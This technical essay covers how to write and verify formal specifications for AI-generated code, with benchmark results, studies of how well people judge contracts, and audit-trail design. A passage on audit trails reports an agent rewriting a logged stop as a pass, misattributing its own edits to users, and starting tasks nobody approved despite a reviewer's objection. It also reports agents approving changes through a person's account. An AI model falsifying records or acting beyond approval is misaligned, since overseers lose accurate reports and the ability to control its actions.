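A specification can still set exact rules for parts of an interface, such as a minimum contrast between text and background or a ban on overlapping buttons. But a shop's sign-up page can satisfy every such rule and still look ugly or confuse customers. The owner can judge how the page looks by opening it, and can check whether it confuses people by watching a few use it. This may also reveal preferences the owner wasn't aware of.

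Outside services limit what a specification can guarantee, because the program's owner doesn't control them. Suppose the mailing-list program gets customers' current addresses from another company. A specification can require the program to store whatever address the service returns, but it can't guarantee that the address is correct, that the service will respond, or that next month's responses will have the same fields. A proof has to assume something about the responses, and if the company changes the response format, that assumption becomes false even though the proof is still valid.

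Run-time contracts are more useful here than proofs. The program can check every response as it arrives and refuse to store a record with a missing or malformed address. The check won't catch an address that looks right but belongs to somebody else, so the owner still needs a way for customers to report mistakes.

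## Checking that a formal specification matches the intent

A proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification matches what the person meant. For example, the specification of IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny, didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the program did so. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) recounts that when researchers switched off the code that removed duplicate requests, Dafny still accepted the program. In a payment system, such a program might charge a customer twice if the customer's computer resent a request because the reply was lost.

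### Too weak and too strong

IronFleet's specification was too weak, so Dafny approved a faulty program. If a specification is too strong, a correct program can fail verification. The precondition and the postcondition can each be too weak or too strong. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a function that searches a sorted list for a number and returns its first position, counting from 0, or −1 if the number isn't there.

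| Mistake | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strong | Each number must be larger than the one before, which excludes [10,20,20,20,30] | The program may do anything with lists that contain repeats |
| Precondition too weak | The list can be in any order, such as [3,2,3] | A correct binary search fails verification, because it works only on sorted lists |
| Postcondition too weak | Any position of the number will do, so 3 is accepted for 20 in [10,20,20,20,30] | A program that returns the wrong position passes |
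| Postcondition too strong | The result can't be −1, so a search for 24 has no acceptable answer | No program passes |

Papers on this subject often use "sound" and "complete" instead. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it isn't too strong and complete if it isn't too weak, but the Verus-SpecGym and VerusEval papers swap the two meanings.

### Two contracts with a missing condition

Lahiri describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the common elements of two lists, a and b. It had two postconditions. One forbade repeats in the result, and the other was:

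x ∈ result ⇒ (x ∈ a and x ∈ b)

This means that anything in the result must be in both lists. Expert reviewers labelled the specification "strong". For [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], it accepts the right answer, [2,3], but it also accepts the empty list. An empty result contains no x that could break the rule, so a program that always returned an empty list would pass verification. The repair is to change "implies" to "if and only if":

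x ∈ result ⇔ (x ∈ a and x ∈ b)

The empty list now fails, because 2 is in both lists but not in the result.

The second case comes from *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The function should return a shortest list from a collection of lists. A model's contract required the result to be as short as the shortest list in the collection, but did not require it to be one of those lists. For the collection {[1,2],[3]}, the answer should be [3], but the contract also permits [9]. Verus accepted the contract and its accompanying program, but it could also accept a program that made up a list of the right length.

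Both contracts contain only true statements about a correct program, so a reader who checks each line in turn won't find the mistake.

### How often models get specifications right

Agarwal and colleagues built Verus-SpecBench, published in May 2026, from 581 problems on the competitive programming site Codeforces. An agent reads each problem in prose and writes a precondition and a postcondition in Verus, but no program. Hidden tests check whether the specification accepts valid inputs, rejects invalid inputs, accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Many tests come from "hacks", inputs that competitors wrote to break each other's solutions. Each problem has at least five tests of each kind, and a specification has to pass them all.

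| Model | Accepted all valid inputs and right outputs | Passed all four kinds of test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

The gap between the columns consists of specifications that accepted everything they should but also something they shouldn't. It is widest for GPT-5.3-Codex, at almost 19 points. The agents could run three sample tests while they worked, but all three were cases the specification should accept, so they had no practical warning that a specification was too weak.

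Some of the failures had nothing to do with intent. The three lowest-scoring models, all open-weight, often wrote specifications that didn't compile, and every agent was limited to $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. Misunderstanding the problem doesn't explain most of GPT-5.3-Codex's failures either. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that it had specified wrongly and that have a single right output for each input, and found that it solved 153 of them in Python.

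Asking a model to check the specification is not a reliable safeguard. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 (26%) that compiled but failed a test.

VerusEval (Wang and colleagues, October 2026) covers a later stage, when a model has written a contract and proof and Verus has accepted them. It collected 13,716 attempts at 762 tasks, made with five models and four systems for generating specifications. Of the attempts Verus accepted, 7,081 could be assessed. VerusEval checked each of their contracts for trivial conditions, ran it on examples, and tried to prove it equivalent to a reference contract. 42.3% passed all three checks, 53.5% failed at least one, and the rest had an incomplete check.

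The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, were well behind the best available by then, so current ones may do better. The comparison between systems will probably stay valid for longer. With one model, Verus accepted 20.6 percentage points more of one system's output than of another's, but the shares of contracts proved equivalent to the reference differed by at most half a point. A high acceptance rate is therefore a poor reason to choose a tool that writes its own specifications.

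### What a failed comparison means

The 53.5% is not an error rate. To compare a contract with its reference, Wang and colleagues had Verus try to prove four statements. P and Q are the model's precondition and postcondition, and P₀ and Q₀ are the reference's:

P₀ ⇒ P  P ⇒ P₀  Q ⇒ Q₀  Q₀ ⇒ Q

If Verus proves all four implications, the contracts are equivalent. For the shortest-list contract, only Q ⇒ Q₀ fails, because [9] satisfies Q but not Q₀.

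Most failures come without a counterexample, so Verus may have missed a proof that exists, just as Dafny rejects correct code that lacks a loop invariant. The method also compares the postconditions on every input, including inputs that both preconditions exclude. Two contracts for finding the smallest number in a list could therefore fail the comparison because they differ only on the empty list, which neither allows. Finally, the difference may be real, but the reference may be wrong.

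Of the contracts that failed a check, 55.0% failed only because a proof did not succeed. Another 44.7% had stronger evidence against them, usually a specific input and output that the contract got wrong. This second group makes up about 24% of all accepted contracts, and the true share with errors could be that high or higher.

### Mistakes in the reference specifications

Wang and colleagues also looked for errors in the references. They selected 61 of the 762 references for review, using signs such as several models independently writing a stronger contract, and reviewers found a probable defect in 36. The researchers chose the most suspicious cases, so this share doesn't estimate the defect rate for the whole set. The most common defect was a missing guarantee, which occurred in 20 cases. For example, one reference for finding the smallest number in a list didn't require the result to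 be in the list. All 11 accepted contracts for that task, from five models, did require it. After the researchers added the condition to the reference, 10 of the 11 contracts were equivalent to the reference.

Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successful solutions for each combination of language and source in the vericoding benchmark. They found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. The models met some of these flawed specifications with trivial programs.

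*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. Its system, LeetProof, wrote Lean specifications for 188 problems from Verina, a benchmark with human-written reference specifications. Aristotle, an AI prover, tried to prove each specification equivalent to its reference, and the researchers inspected by hand those it could not prove equivalent.

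| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent | 150 |
| Fault in the reference | 16 |
| Harmless difference in the precondition | 14 |
| Problem statement open to more than one reading | 3 |
| LeetProof's postcondition too strong | 2 |
| LeetProof's specification wrong | 3 |

The references had more faults than LeetProof's specifications, and Verina's maintainers have acknowledged 15 of the 16 faults. But Verina's problems had been public for a long time, so the model may have seen them in training. The researchers also decided for themselves which differences were harmless. The Codeforces problems had tests that people wrote specifically to catch mistakes, which may partly explain why models did worse on them.

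### Looking for trivial conditions

The quickest check is to have a verifier try to prove that no input satisfies the precondition, or that every output satisfies the postcondition. If either proof succeeds, the contract doesn't constrain the code's output.

In VerusEval, this check caught only 104 of the 7,081 accepted contracts, but empty specifications are much more common elsewhere. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 Java program specifications that a verifier had accepted and found that 22.7% had no postcondition. In more than half of those, the model had returned the original program with no specification at all, and the verifier accepted it because there was nothing to prove.

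Contradictory preconditions are less obvious. Houdini, an older tool, starts with a large set of candidate conditions and deletes those the verifier disproves. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so incompatible ones accumulate. Houdini had the highest acceptance rate in the study, 94.2% on one benchmark, but in 90.7% of its accepted specifications with a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid test input.

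A contract can pass this check and still say very little. The shortest-list contract does, because it rules out lists of the wrong length.

### Running the specification on examples

A person can test a specification with examples before anyone writes the program. They supply cases of the same four kinds as in Verus-SpecBench and check that the specification correctly accepts or rejects each one. This may require extra software, because a verifier's language can include statements about infinitely many values, which a computer can't check one by one. Agarwal and colleagues extended a Verus feature that turns many specifications into ordinary Rust code.

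In VerusEval, examples showed that 23.6% of the accepted contracts were wrong. Of those that passed every available example, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference. To test the examples, Wang and colleagues made 943 versions of good contracts, each with a known change. The examples caught 81.8% of them. They missed some changes because no example tested the altered condition alone. In one task, the contract required a number N to be positive and a list to have N items. The examples missed the deletion of the first condition because every invalid example had a list of the wrong length. Each invalid input should therefore break only one condition.

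The examples caught none of the 72 postconditions that the researchers had made stronger. The expected outputs all came from running the reference program, and the stronger postconditions were still true of what the program did. For the collection {[3],[4]}, either list is a correct answer. If the program always returns the first, a contract that requires the first will pass every example taken from it. Someone has to add [4] as another correct answer to show that the contract is too strong.

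LeetProof had the same difficulty. Its three wrong specifications each imposed a limit that was wrong only in unusual cases, and none of its examples included such a case. A model had written the examples as well as the specifications, so the same misreadings could appear in both.

### Changing the outputs

People tend to think of right answers more readily than wrong ones, but a program can generate wrong answers by altering right ones, for example by adding 1 to a number, changing true to false or deleting an item from a list. If the specification accepts an altered answer, it may be too weak.

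Feng and colleagues applied this method, also using random values, to the reference specifications in Verina and another Lean benchmark, CLEVER. Together with tests of the right answers, it found 13 problems in Verina and 18 in CLEVER. Most of the faults they found in the two sets were postconditions that were too weak. Finding the 13 in Verina took nine minutes of computing. Equivalence proofs brought that total to 16 but took about eight hours. In LeetProof's own specifications, testing caught two of the seven errors that a model acting as judge had missed.

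Misu and colleagues' tool, Spec-Harness, reports four separate scores, one for each row of the table on sorted lists. They illustrate the need for separate scores with a contract for a function that swaps the case of letters and leaves other characters alone. The precondition was too strong because it excluded "+", which the function handles correctly. The postcondition was too weak because it required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so it accepted "Q" as the output for "a". An agent could not tell from a single score that it should relax the precondition and tighten the postcondition.

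Of the 14,934 accepted Java specifications that were scored, 35.6% both held on at least three-quarters of the valid examples and rejected at least three-quarters of the altered outputs. Newer agents then received the scores as feedback. The table shows the share of tasks on which the final specification passed the verifier and reached both thresholds on examples the agent hadn't seen. Each benchmark had 120 tasks.

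| Agent and model | Benchmark | Verifier only | With Spec-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol | SpecGenBench | 60% | 75% |
| Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol | FormalBench | 25% | 41% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | SpecGenBench | 52% | 62% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | FormalBench | 23% | 28% |

The last improvement could be due to chance, but the other three are statistically significant. Better specifications were also harder to prove. With feedback, the share of Claude Code's specifications that passed the verifier fell from 86% to 74% on SpecGenBench and from 68% to 45% on FormalBench. This is probably a good trade for users, because they can see when a proof fails but not when a verified specification guarantees nothing useful.

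Scoring a specification by whether it rejects altered outputs can give the wrong result. An altered output may still be correct, as [4] is for {[3],[4]}, so a specification may lose points for accepting it. Spec-Harness doesn't check side effects, such as whether the function changes other data. Spec-Harness and two human raters agreed on whether a specification was adequate in 67 of 100 cases. Spec-Harness also takes its correct answers from an existing program, so a specification that describes a bug in that program will score well.

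### Changing the program

DafnyCert makes a small change to the program, rather than to its outputs, and uses Dafny to check whether the new version still meets the specification. It then runs both versions on the same inputs. If both pass verification but give different results on some input, the specification allows more than one behaviour, and the changed program and that input together prove it.

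One function calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its only postcondition was that the result must be at least 0, though the benchmark had labelled this specification "strong". DafnyCert replaced the program with one that always returns 0, and Dafny accepted it. The original program returns 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

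DafnyCert shows that a specification allows only one behaviour by having Dafny prove, from the contract alone, that any two results for the same input must be equal. Silva and colleagues proved that 587 specifications were strong, meaning they allow only one behaviour, and 3,323 were weak. They obtained 91.3% of these results automatically. In single-function files from the VeriEquivBench benchmark, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. Those labels were based on how a model had produced the specifications. People had also mislabelled 19 of the 218 specifications in another set.

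A specification is "weak" here if it allows more than one result. Lahiri's repaired specification for common elements is weak because it accepts both [2,3] and [3,2], which is a fault only if the order matters. A "strong" specification can still require the wrong behaviour. For example, one that allows only keep-first is strong even if the person wanted drop-repeats. DafnyCert also considers only the inputs that the precondition allows, so it can't detect a precondition that excludes too much.

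### Comparing independent versions

Another way to find mistakes is to have two people or models write the specification separately from the same request, then try to prove the two versions equivalent. The smallest-number task shows how this can expose a condition that one writer forgot. It can also catch a condition that the request doesn't support. In LeetProof, comparison with the references revealed two postconditions that were too strong because they imposed rules, such as how to break a tie, that the problem didn't contain.

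The proofs that fail suggest where to look. If one contract is stronger than the other, either it has an unnecessary condition or the other lacks a necessary one, and the original request may show which. A majority vote wouldn't settle this, because several models can misread the request in the same way. Shared misreadings also limit Monperrus's comparison of programs.

### Asking the user

The user decides whether a specification is right, but doesn't have to read it. Their answers to TiCoder's yes-or-no questions about examples can determine what a specification should require, as well as which program to keep.

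Lahiri's example is a request to find the shared elements of two lists. TiCoder prompts the user to say whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. A user who answers no wants each shared number once, which agrees with the rule against repeats in GPT-4's specification. For a user who answers yes, the repaired specification would be wrong, yet it could pass every automatic check if none of the examples contained repeated numbers.

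The questions can come from the automatic checks. DafnyCert's result for the ladder could become "If the only rung is at height 463 and the maximum step is 1, is it acceptable to add no rungs?" A user can answer that without knowing Dafny. A failed comparison can also yield a question if a tool finds an input on which the two specifications differ.

Each answer settles only the cases it distinguishes, and people will tire of answering long before they cover a large program. Lahiri therefore wants tools to rank questions by how many bugs the answers are likely to prevent. Generating enough candidate programs for TiCoder to compare takes a lot of computation when the code is large, and he lists finding a more efficient method among the open problems.

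## What people can review afterwards

A user can settle what a specification should require while they are there to answer questions. The people who review the program later often have only the files. Suppose someone takes over the mailing-list program a year from now and finds a function that keeps the last copy of each customer. To decide whether it is right, they need to:

- understand the statement of what the function should do
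- check the code against that statement without taking the agent's word for it
- trace each change in the code to the requirement behind it
- find out who last edited the statement, because a rule the owner approved can look just like a guess an agent wrote down

### How much there is to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times,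 so the average load per reviewer had roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The table doesn't prove that people paid less attention to each change, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment. The share of changes that developers later reverted didn't rise, although that measure misses many defects and doesn't show whether anyone still understands the code. The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so most firms have probably seen a smaller increase.

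In open-source AI projects, the difference is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and that the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of the developers it surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. This saves time, but a reviewer who relies on a model's summary is trusting a second model to catch the coding agent's mistakes.

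### The signal temporal logic experiment

Reading a short formal statement could be a good substitute for reading all that code, if people can tell whether the statement is right. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether they can, using signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must happen and when. Robotics researchers use such rules to limit a robot's plans, and often call them interpretable. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, and none had tested it on anyone but the paper's own authors.

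Their own experiment had 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. A case showed the starting positions and a rule that limited the blue team's plans. To win, blue had to avoid the red players and bring the flag home. Participants could answer that the rule was valid (every plan that obeyed it would win), that no plan could obey it, or that it allowed blue to lose.

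A simple rule of this kind could be:

F[0,20](at flag) ∧ F[0,30](at home) ∧ G[0,30](distance to red ≥ 2)

F means "at some point in this period" and G means "throughout this period". The rule is too weak because it doesn't always require blue to take the flag home. If blue starts at home, it meets the condition of being home at step 0, so it can walk to the flag and stay there. A reader who imagines only a plan in which blue fetches the flag, takes it home and stays away from red will approve the rule.

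Participants judged the rules correctly 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. Half the rules were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. People were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that many looked for a single winning plan instead of considering all the plans a rule allowed.

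Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were very confident, and as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The others were slightly less confident in their wrong answers, but the difference was too small to be useful. Onagh and Nayebi saw similar overconfidence in people who prompted without a specification.

Unfamiliar symbols don't explain the low scores. Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats.

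In a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), 55 people each judged ten rules as valid or invalid. They averaged 65% ± 15%, where guessing would have scored 50%. Two of the three groups had to draw three winning plans before calling a rule valid, or one losing plan before calling it invalid. These groups scored 66% and 67%, compared with 62% for the group that drew nothing, and the differences weren't significant. With about 15 people per group in the analysis, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Hurley and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in the exercise, since three winning plans don't show that every plan wins.

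### How well programmers judge contracts

Siu and colleagues caution against applying their figures directly to real work. Most of their participants had no training, the game was new to everyone, and real reviewers have more to lose from a wrong answer. A programmer reading a Python contract is in a better position than those participants, because the language is familiar and the contract usually describes one function's result instead of a whole sequence of movements.

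*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) provides a much closer test. In the study, 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, saw short functions from HumanEval along with postconditions written by a language model. They could assume that each function was correct and had to judge its postcondition. They recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident either way. If half the postconditions in a batch were incorrect, these rates imply that only about 59% of those the programmers approved would be correct.

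The largest difference concerned a function that returns the common elements of two lists, sorted and without repeats. This was the faulty contract, with `ret` as the result:

```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
    if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

It looks reasonable, but for the lists [1,1,2] and [1,4] it compares the right answer, [1], with [1,1] and rejects it. Only 10% of the people who saw this contract noticed that it was wrong. For the same function, 92% approved the contract that the study counted as correct:

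```python
assert all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret)
    and ret == sorted(set(ret))
```

This one accepts every right answer, but it also accepts an empty list when there are common elements. The GPT-4 specification that expert reviewers had called strong has the same gap. The study counted a contract as incorrect only if it was too strong. To assess weakness, it had people rate how completely each contract described the function. Those ratings correlated only weakly with the number of bugs a contract could catch (ρ = 0.18), so the experiment gives little reason to expect reviewers to spot missing conditions reliably.

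Experience with Python, assertions or language models made no detectable difference. People took an average of 123 seconds to reject a faulty contract and 97 seconds to wrongly approve one. In a smaller study, ten people explained their reasoning aloud. They did best when they could match each part of the contract to a phrase in the function's description. When they used intuition, they were wrong in seven of 12 cases.

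The assertions came from older models, so current models would make fewer mistakes. People would be no better at finding them, though, and rarer mistakes may be easier to miss.

There is less evidence about full formal specifications. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 students trained in ACSL, a contract language for C, rated model-written specifications about as highly as the reference specifications. They rated how helpful the specifications were and how well they captured the program's purpose, but the study didn't measure whether the students could find a fault. In the signal temporal logic experiment, people preferred English but did no better with it, so good ratings are weak evidence of understanding.

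### How well people read scenarios and data files

Given-When-Then scenarios look much easier to read. In *From Law to Gherkin*, Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B turn 30 passages of Canadian food-safety law into 60 specifications in this format. Ten students each assessed 12 specifications against the law, so each specification was assessed by two students.

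| Quality | Ratings in the top two of five categories |
|---|---|
| Clear | 100% |
| Relevant to the law | 95% |
| Complete | 94% |
| One purpose per scenario | 93% |
| Saves time | 92% |

The students' comments were less favourable, with 64 of the 105 pointing out a possible problem. One passage requires labels on certain imported foods to show "Imported by" or "Imported for", in English and French, before the name of the responsible Canadian company. The generated scenario was easy to read and required the company's name and address, but it left out those words and would have led to an illegal label.

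Hassani and colleagues consider omissions the most serious risk, because a program could pass every test based on a scenario with an omission and still break the law. They had no list of the actual errors, so the study can't show how many the students missed. But it does show that readers can find omissions when they have the source text beside the specification. A maintainer who has only the scenario can't make that comparison, which is a good reason to keep the original request.

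The format of a data file makes little difference to readers. In *Reading Between the Curly Braces* (He, Cutler and McNutt, 2026), 215 people recruited online each used one of seven formats, including JSON, YAML, TOML and XML, to answer questions about a file, write one from a picture and edit another. Reading accuracy, reading time and perceived difficulty didn't differ significantly between formats, but participants did better at adding new fields with TOML, YAML and HJSON (a version of JSON with looser syntax) than with XML.

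Two-thirds of these people had at most two years of programming experience, and the questions were about facts such as a student's exam grade. Finding `repeated_numbers: drop_all` in a file is a similar task. Deciding whether `drop_all` was the right choice is harder, and the experiment didn't test that.

He, Cutler and McNutt also interviewed nine experienced developers, for whom tools and team conventions mattered more than syntax. Standard JSON has no comments, so a writer who wants to explain a rule to later reviewers must do so elsewhere. YAML allows comments, but some tools delete them when they save the file.

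### What an audit trail recorded

A reviewer who understands a requirement still has to find out whether the code meets it and who agreed to it. To help with this, Abdo and Brom's workflow has the user approve a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list, in that order. Each document has a status field that should change only after the user agrees. Each task lists the files it may change, so a reader can in principle trace a changed file back to a task and then to the decision that led to it.

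A reviewing agent checks each document for a fixed set of defects. In the four projects with surviving reports, its first review found a problem serious enough to block progress in 15 of 20 documents, including every specification and every task list. Among the blocking problems, it reported an approved decision missing from the specification eight times and a criterion with no matching step in the plan three times. Nobody checked how many of the findings were real. The agent's instructions described a report with no defects as the usual result, but only five of its 111 reports had none, so it may have been too critical.

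Of the workflow's 247 file comparisons, 11 flagged undeclared changes, mostly by cloud-storage software:

| Source of the undeclared change | Checks |
|---|---|
| Cloud-storage software altered, restored or added files | 6 |
| The agent in charge made edits that its log attributes to the users' requests or permission | 3 |
| A verification command rebuilt files | 1 |
| The agent doing the task ran an extra check that left files behind | 1 |

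The weakness was that the agent in charge both ran the checks and wrote the log. In one case it recorded a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the entry to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the original entry survived. Abdo and Brom also found undeclared changes in entries that the agent had recorded as clean.

Approvals had the same problem. The agent in charge once asked whether to keep or replace a chapter's figures. It treated an ambiguous reply as consent and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved them, but the agent in charge edited the tasks and started them within two minutes. The users later had the replacement reversed.

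These cases come from Abdo and Brom's own projects, and Claude Code analysed logs it had written, so the counts aren't estimates of how often such things happen elsewhere. But the cases show why a reviewer can't treat a log that an agent can edit as independent evidence. Abdo and Brom suggest that ordinary software should run the checks and enforce the stops, though they haven't tested this.

### Tracing a change and identifying its author

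The simplest way to trace a change is to number the requirements. If "MAIL-3" is the rule that a current address replaces an old one, the name of the test and the description of the code change can both include "MAIL-3". A program can then list requirements without tests and changes without requirements. It can't check whether a change labelled MAIL-3 implements the rule, so the reviewer still has to look at the test or the code.

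Version control records which account last edited each line, whether the line is prose, YAML, a test or Dafny. But agents often work through a person's account. Abdo and Brom cite a study of a financial technology startup that had begun requiring someone other than the author to approve each change. Of the 263 changes merged after that, 71 were approved only by an agent using the technical lead's account. For the history to show what a person decided, agents need their own accounts, without permission to approve changes.

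The formats differ more on the other three needs:

| Format | Understanding it | Checking the code without trusting the agent | Tracing a change to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | Easy to read and easy to misread | The reviewer has to read the code or try the program | Needs numbered requirements |
| Structured format | Individual decisions are easy to find | A validator checks the form, and scenarios can run as tests | Each field or scenario can have its own number |
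| Tests | Each case is clear, but the general rule may not be | The reviewer runs them, which covers only the tested inputs | A test's name can include the requirement's number |
| Contracts | Programmers miss many faults | The program checks them on every call | They sit beside the code they describe |
| Formal specification | Hard, even for some trained people | The reviewer runs the verifier, which covers all allowed inputs | A failed proof can point to the condition that a change broke |

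The checks in the third column are only as trustworthy as the files they use. A reviewer can rerun a proof instead of trusting the agent's report, but still needs to check that the agent hasn't weakened the specification since a person approved it.

### Is there a trade-off between checking and reading?

The table suggests that people have the most trouble reading the formats that machines check best. The experiments loosely fit this pattern. People scored 45% on temporal logic and about 61% on Python contracts, while people in the TiCoder study, who had tests to help them, got 84% of their judgements right. But the experiments differed in their participants, tasks and number of possible answers. A fair comparison would give similar people the same requirements in each format and count the faults they find.

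The notation may also matter less than how many cases a statement covers. A reader can check a test by working out the answer for its one case and comparing, but a contract covers every case, so the reader has to search for one that breaks it. English sentences about every case pose the same difficulty, which would explain why translating the temporal logic rules didn't help. If so, rewriting formal specifications in plain language will make them more pleasant to read but won't make faults much easier to find.

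### Pairing a readable statement with a checkable one

A common proposal is to keep both a contract for the machine and an explanation for the person. Kaufman and colleagues tested this too. Some of their contracts had no comment, while others had a comment that matched the contract exactly, added a condition, omitted one, or added one condition and omitted another.

Comments didn't significantly improve the accuracy of people's judgements, even when they matched exactly. People were significantly less accurate with comments that left out a condition than with exact ones (p = 0.037). They were right 54% of the time with these incomplete comments and 63% with no comment, though that difference could be chance. They were also more confident with an incomplete comment than with none (4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99). The analysis didn't correct for multiple comparisons, so the harm from incomplete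 comments is less certain than the lack of benefit from comments in general.

A mismatch is especially hard to notice for someone who can read only one of the two statements. The shop owner could approve the sentence "keep the current address" while the contract beside it requires the program to keep the last address in the file. The program would pass its checks, and the owner would think those checks covered the sentence.

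Given-When-Then scenarios can still have this problem, even though the readable sentence is also the test. Somebody, often an agent, has to write the code that connects each line to the program. If the code for "Then the result is [4, 3, 1]" checks only that the result has three numbers, the test will also pass for [4, 2, 3]. A reviewer therefore has to read the connecting code at least once, and again whenever it changes.

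Outdated explanations can mislead agents as well as people. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment with 320 runs of Claude Code and Codex in which the instruction file no longer matched the code. Agents given no corrective instruction followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices.

Examples computed from the contract are safer for reviewers than a written explanation. A model can describe a contract wrongly, but a program that runs the contract on an example correctly reports whether the contract accepts it. For the faulty common-elements contract, a tool could display "[1,1,2] and [1,4], result [1]: rejected". A reviewer would see the mistake at once, whereas nine out of ten participants failed to find it by reading. For the other contract, the tool could show that it accepts an empty list as the result for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4].

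*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents pick, a tool built on this principle. A language model writes about four versions of a formal expression, and pick computes examples on which they differ. If the user wants a pattern that recognises Unix file paths, they may have to decide whether "../a/" and "//" should count. Pick drops a version after two of the user's answers contradict it. If no version survives, the user learns that the request or the model's attempts need to be re-examined.

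People chose significantly more accurately with pick than by inspecting the expressions, both for text patterns and for access rules. With a temporal logic, novices did as well as trained people. Hurley and colleagues' participants had to think of their own examples, while pick finds examples that distinguish the versions. This may be why pick helped more, but the tasks also differed.

The method requires calculating exactly where two expressions differ. This is possible for the languages that Prasad and colleagues used, but not for contracts in general. A tool can still search for revealing examples by altering outputs or programs, as Spec-Harness and DafnyCert do, but it may not find any, so a reviewer who sees only sensible examples can't be sure that the contract is right.

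## Choosing and combining formats for a given task

One task can contain decisions that suit different formats. Wagner and colleagues describe a threshold past which a formal version is shorter than prose, and this threshold applies to each part of a task separately. In a payment program, for example, the sums have to be exactly right, but almost any polite error message will do.

The formal version in their comparison is a complete program. A one-line invariant is also formal, but it specifies only one property, so it can take little effort to write even when most details don't matter.

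### Five steps

1. List the decisions that the request leaves open.
2. Mark those for which a wrong answer would be costly or hard to undo. The agent can settle the others and report what it chose.
3. For each marked decision, pick the cheapest format that would expose a wrong answer.
4. Name the person who approves each statement, and decide whether the agent may edit it.
5. Agree on what happens when a requirement changes.

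Agents can help with the list. An O'Reilly article suggests having one agent draft the smallest specification that would let another work safely, including assumptions and open questions. A different agent then looks for ways a program could meet the written criteria and still violate the intent. When code already exists, Monperrus suggests checking whether the specification describes each of the code's calls to outside services and each of its error conditions.

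For the second step, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* offers a similar rule in its sample prompts, which tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them, but to stop before irreversible or destructive actions. This rule covers what the agent does while it works, but the program's later effects can be much harder to reverse. For example, a developer can undo an edit to a payment function, but not the payments the function has already sent. The person therefore has to mark decisions according to their consequences after release.

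In the third step, the effort a format requires includes the time people need to read it. A test is enough if a few inputs can distinguish correct code from incorrect code. A rule that must hold after any sequence of events may justify a contract or a proof.

### A function that refunds card payments

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to "write a function that refunds a card payment". The request leaves at least six decisions open:

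| Decision | If the agent guesses wrong | Format | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What matters most when a case is unclear? | The program may pay when it should wait | Prose | Owner |
| Which currencies and amounts can it handle alone? | A typing error sends 5,000 euros instead of 50 | Schema | Owner |
| Does a repeated request mean a second refund? | The customer gets the money twice | Test | Owner |
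| What if the customer has also disputed the payment with their bank? | The shop may pay twice | Test | Owner |
| Can several refunds add up to more than the payment? | The losses have no limit | Proved invariant | Owner and a programmer |
| What do the error messages say? | Someone rewords them later | None | Nobody |

The prose gives the purpose and the priorities:

```
Customers should get their money back the same day.
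Never paying twice matters more than speed.
If it is unclear whether a refund has already gone out,
stop and pass the case to the support team.
```

The schema gives the limits and currencies, with amounts in cents:

```yaml
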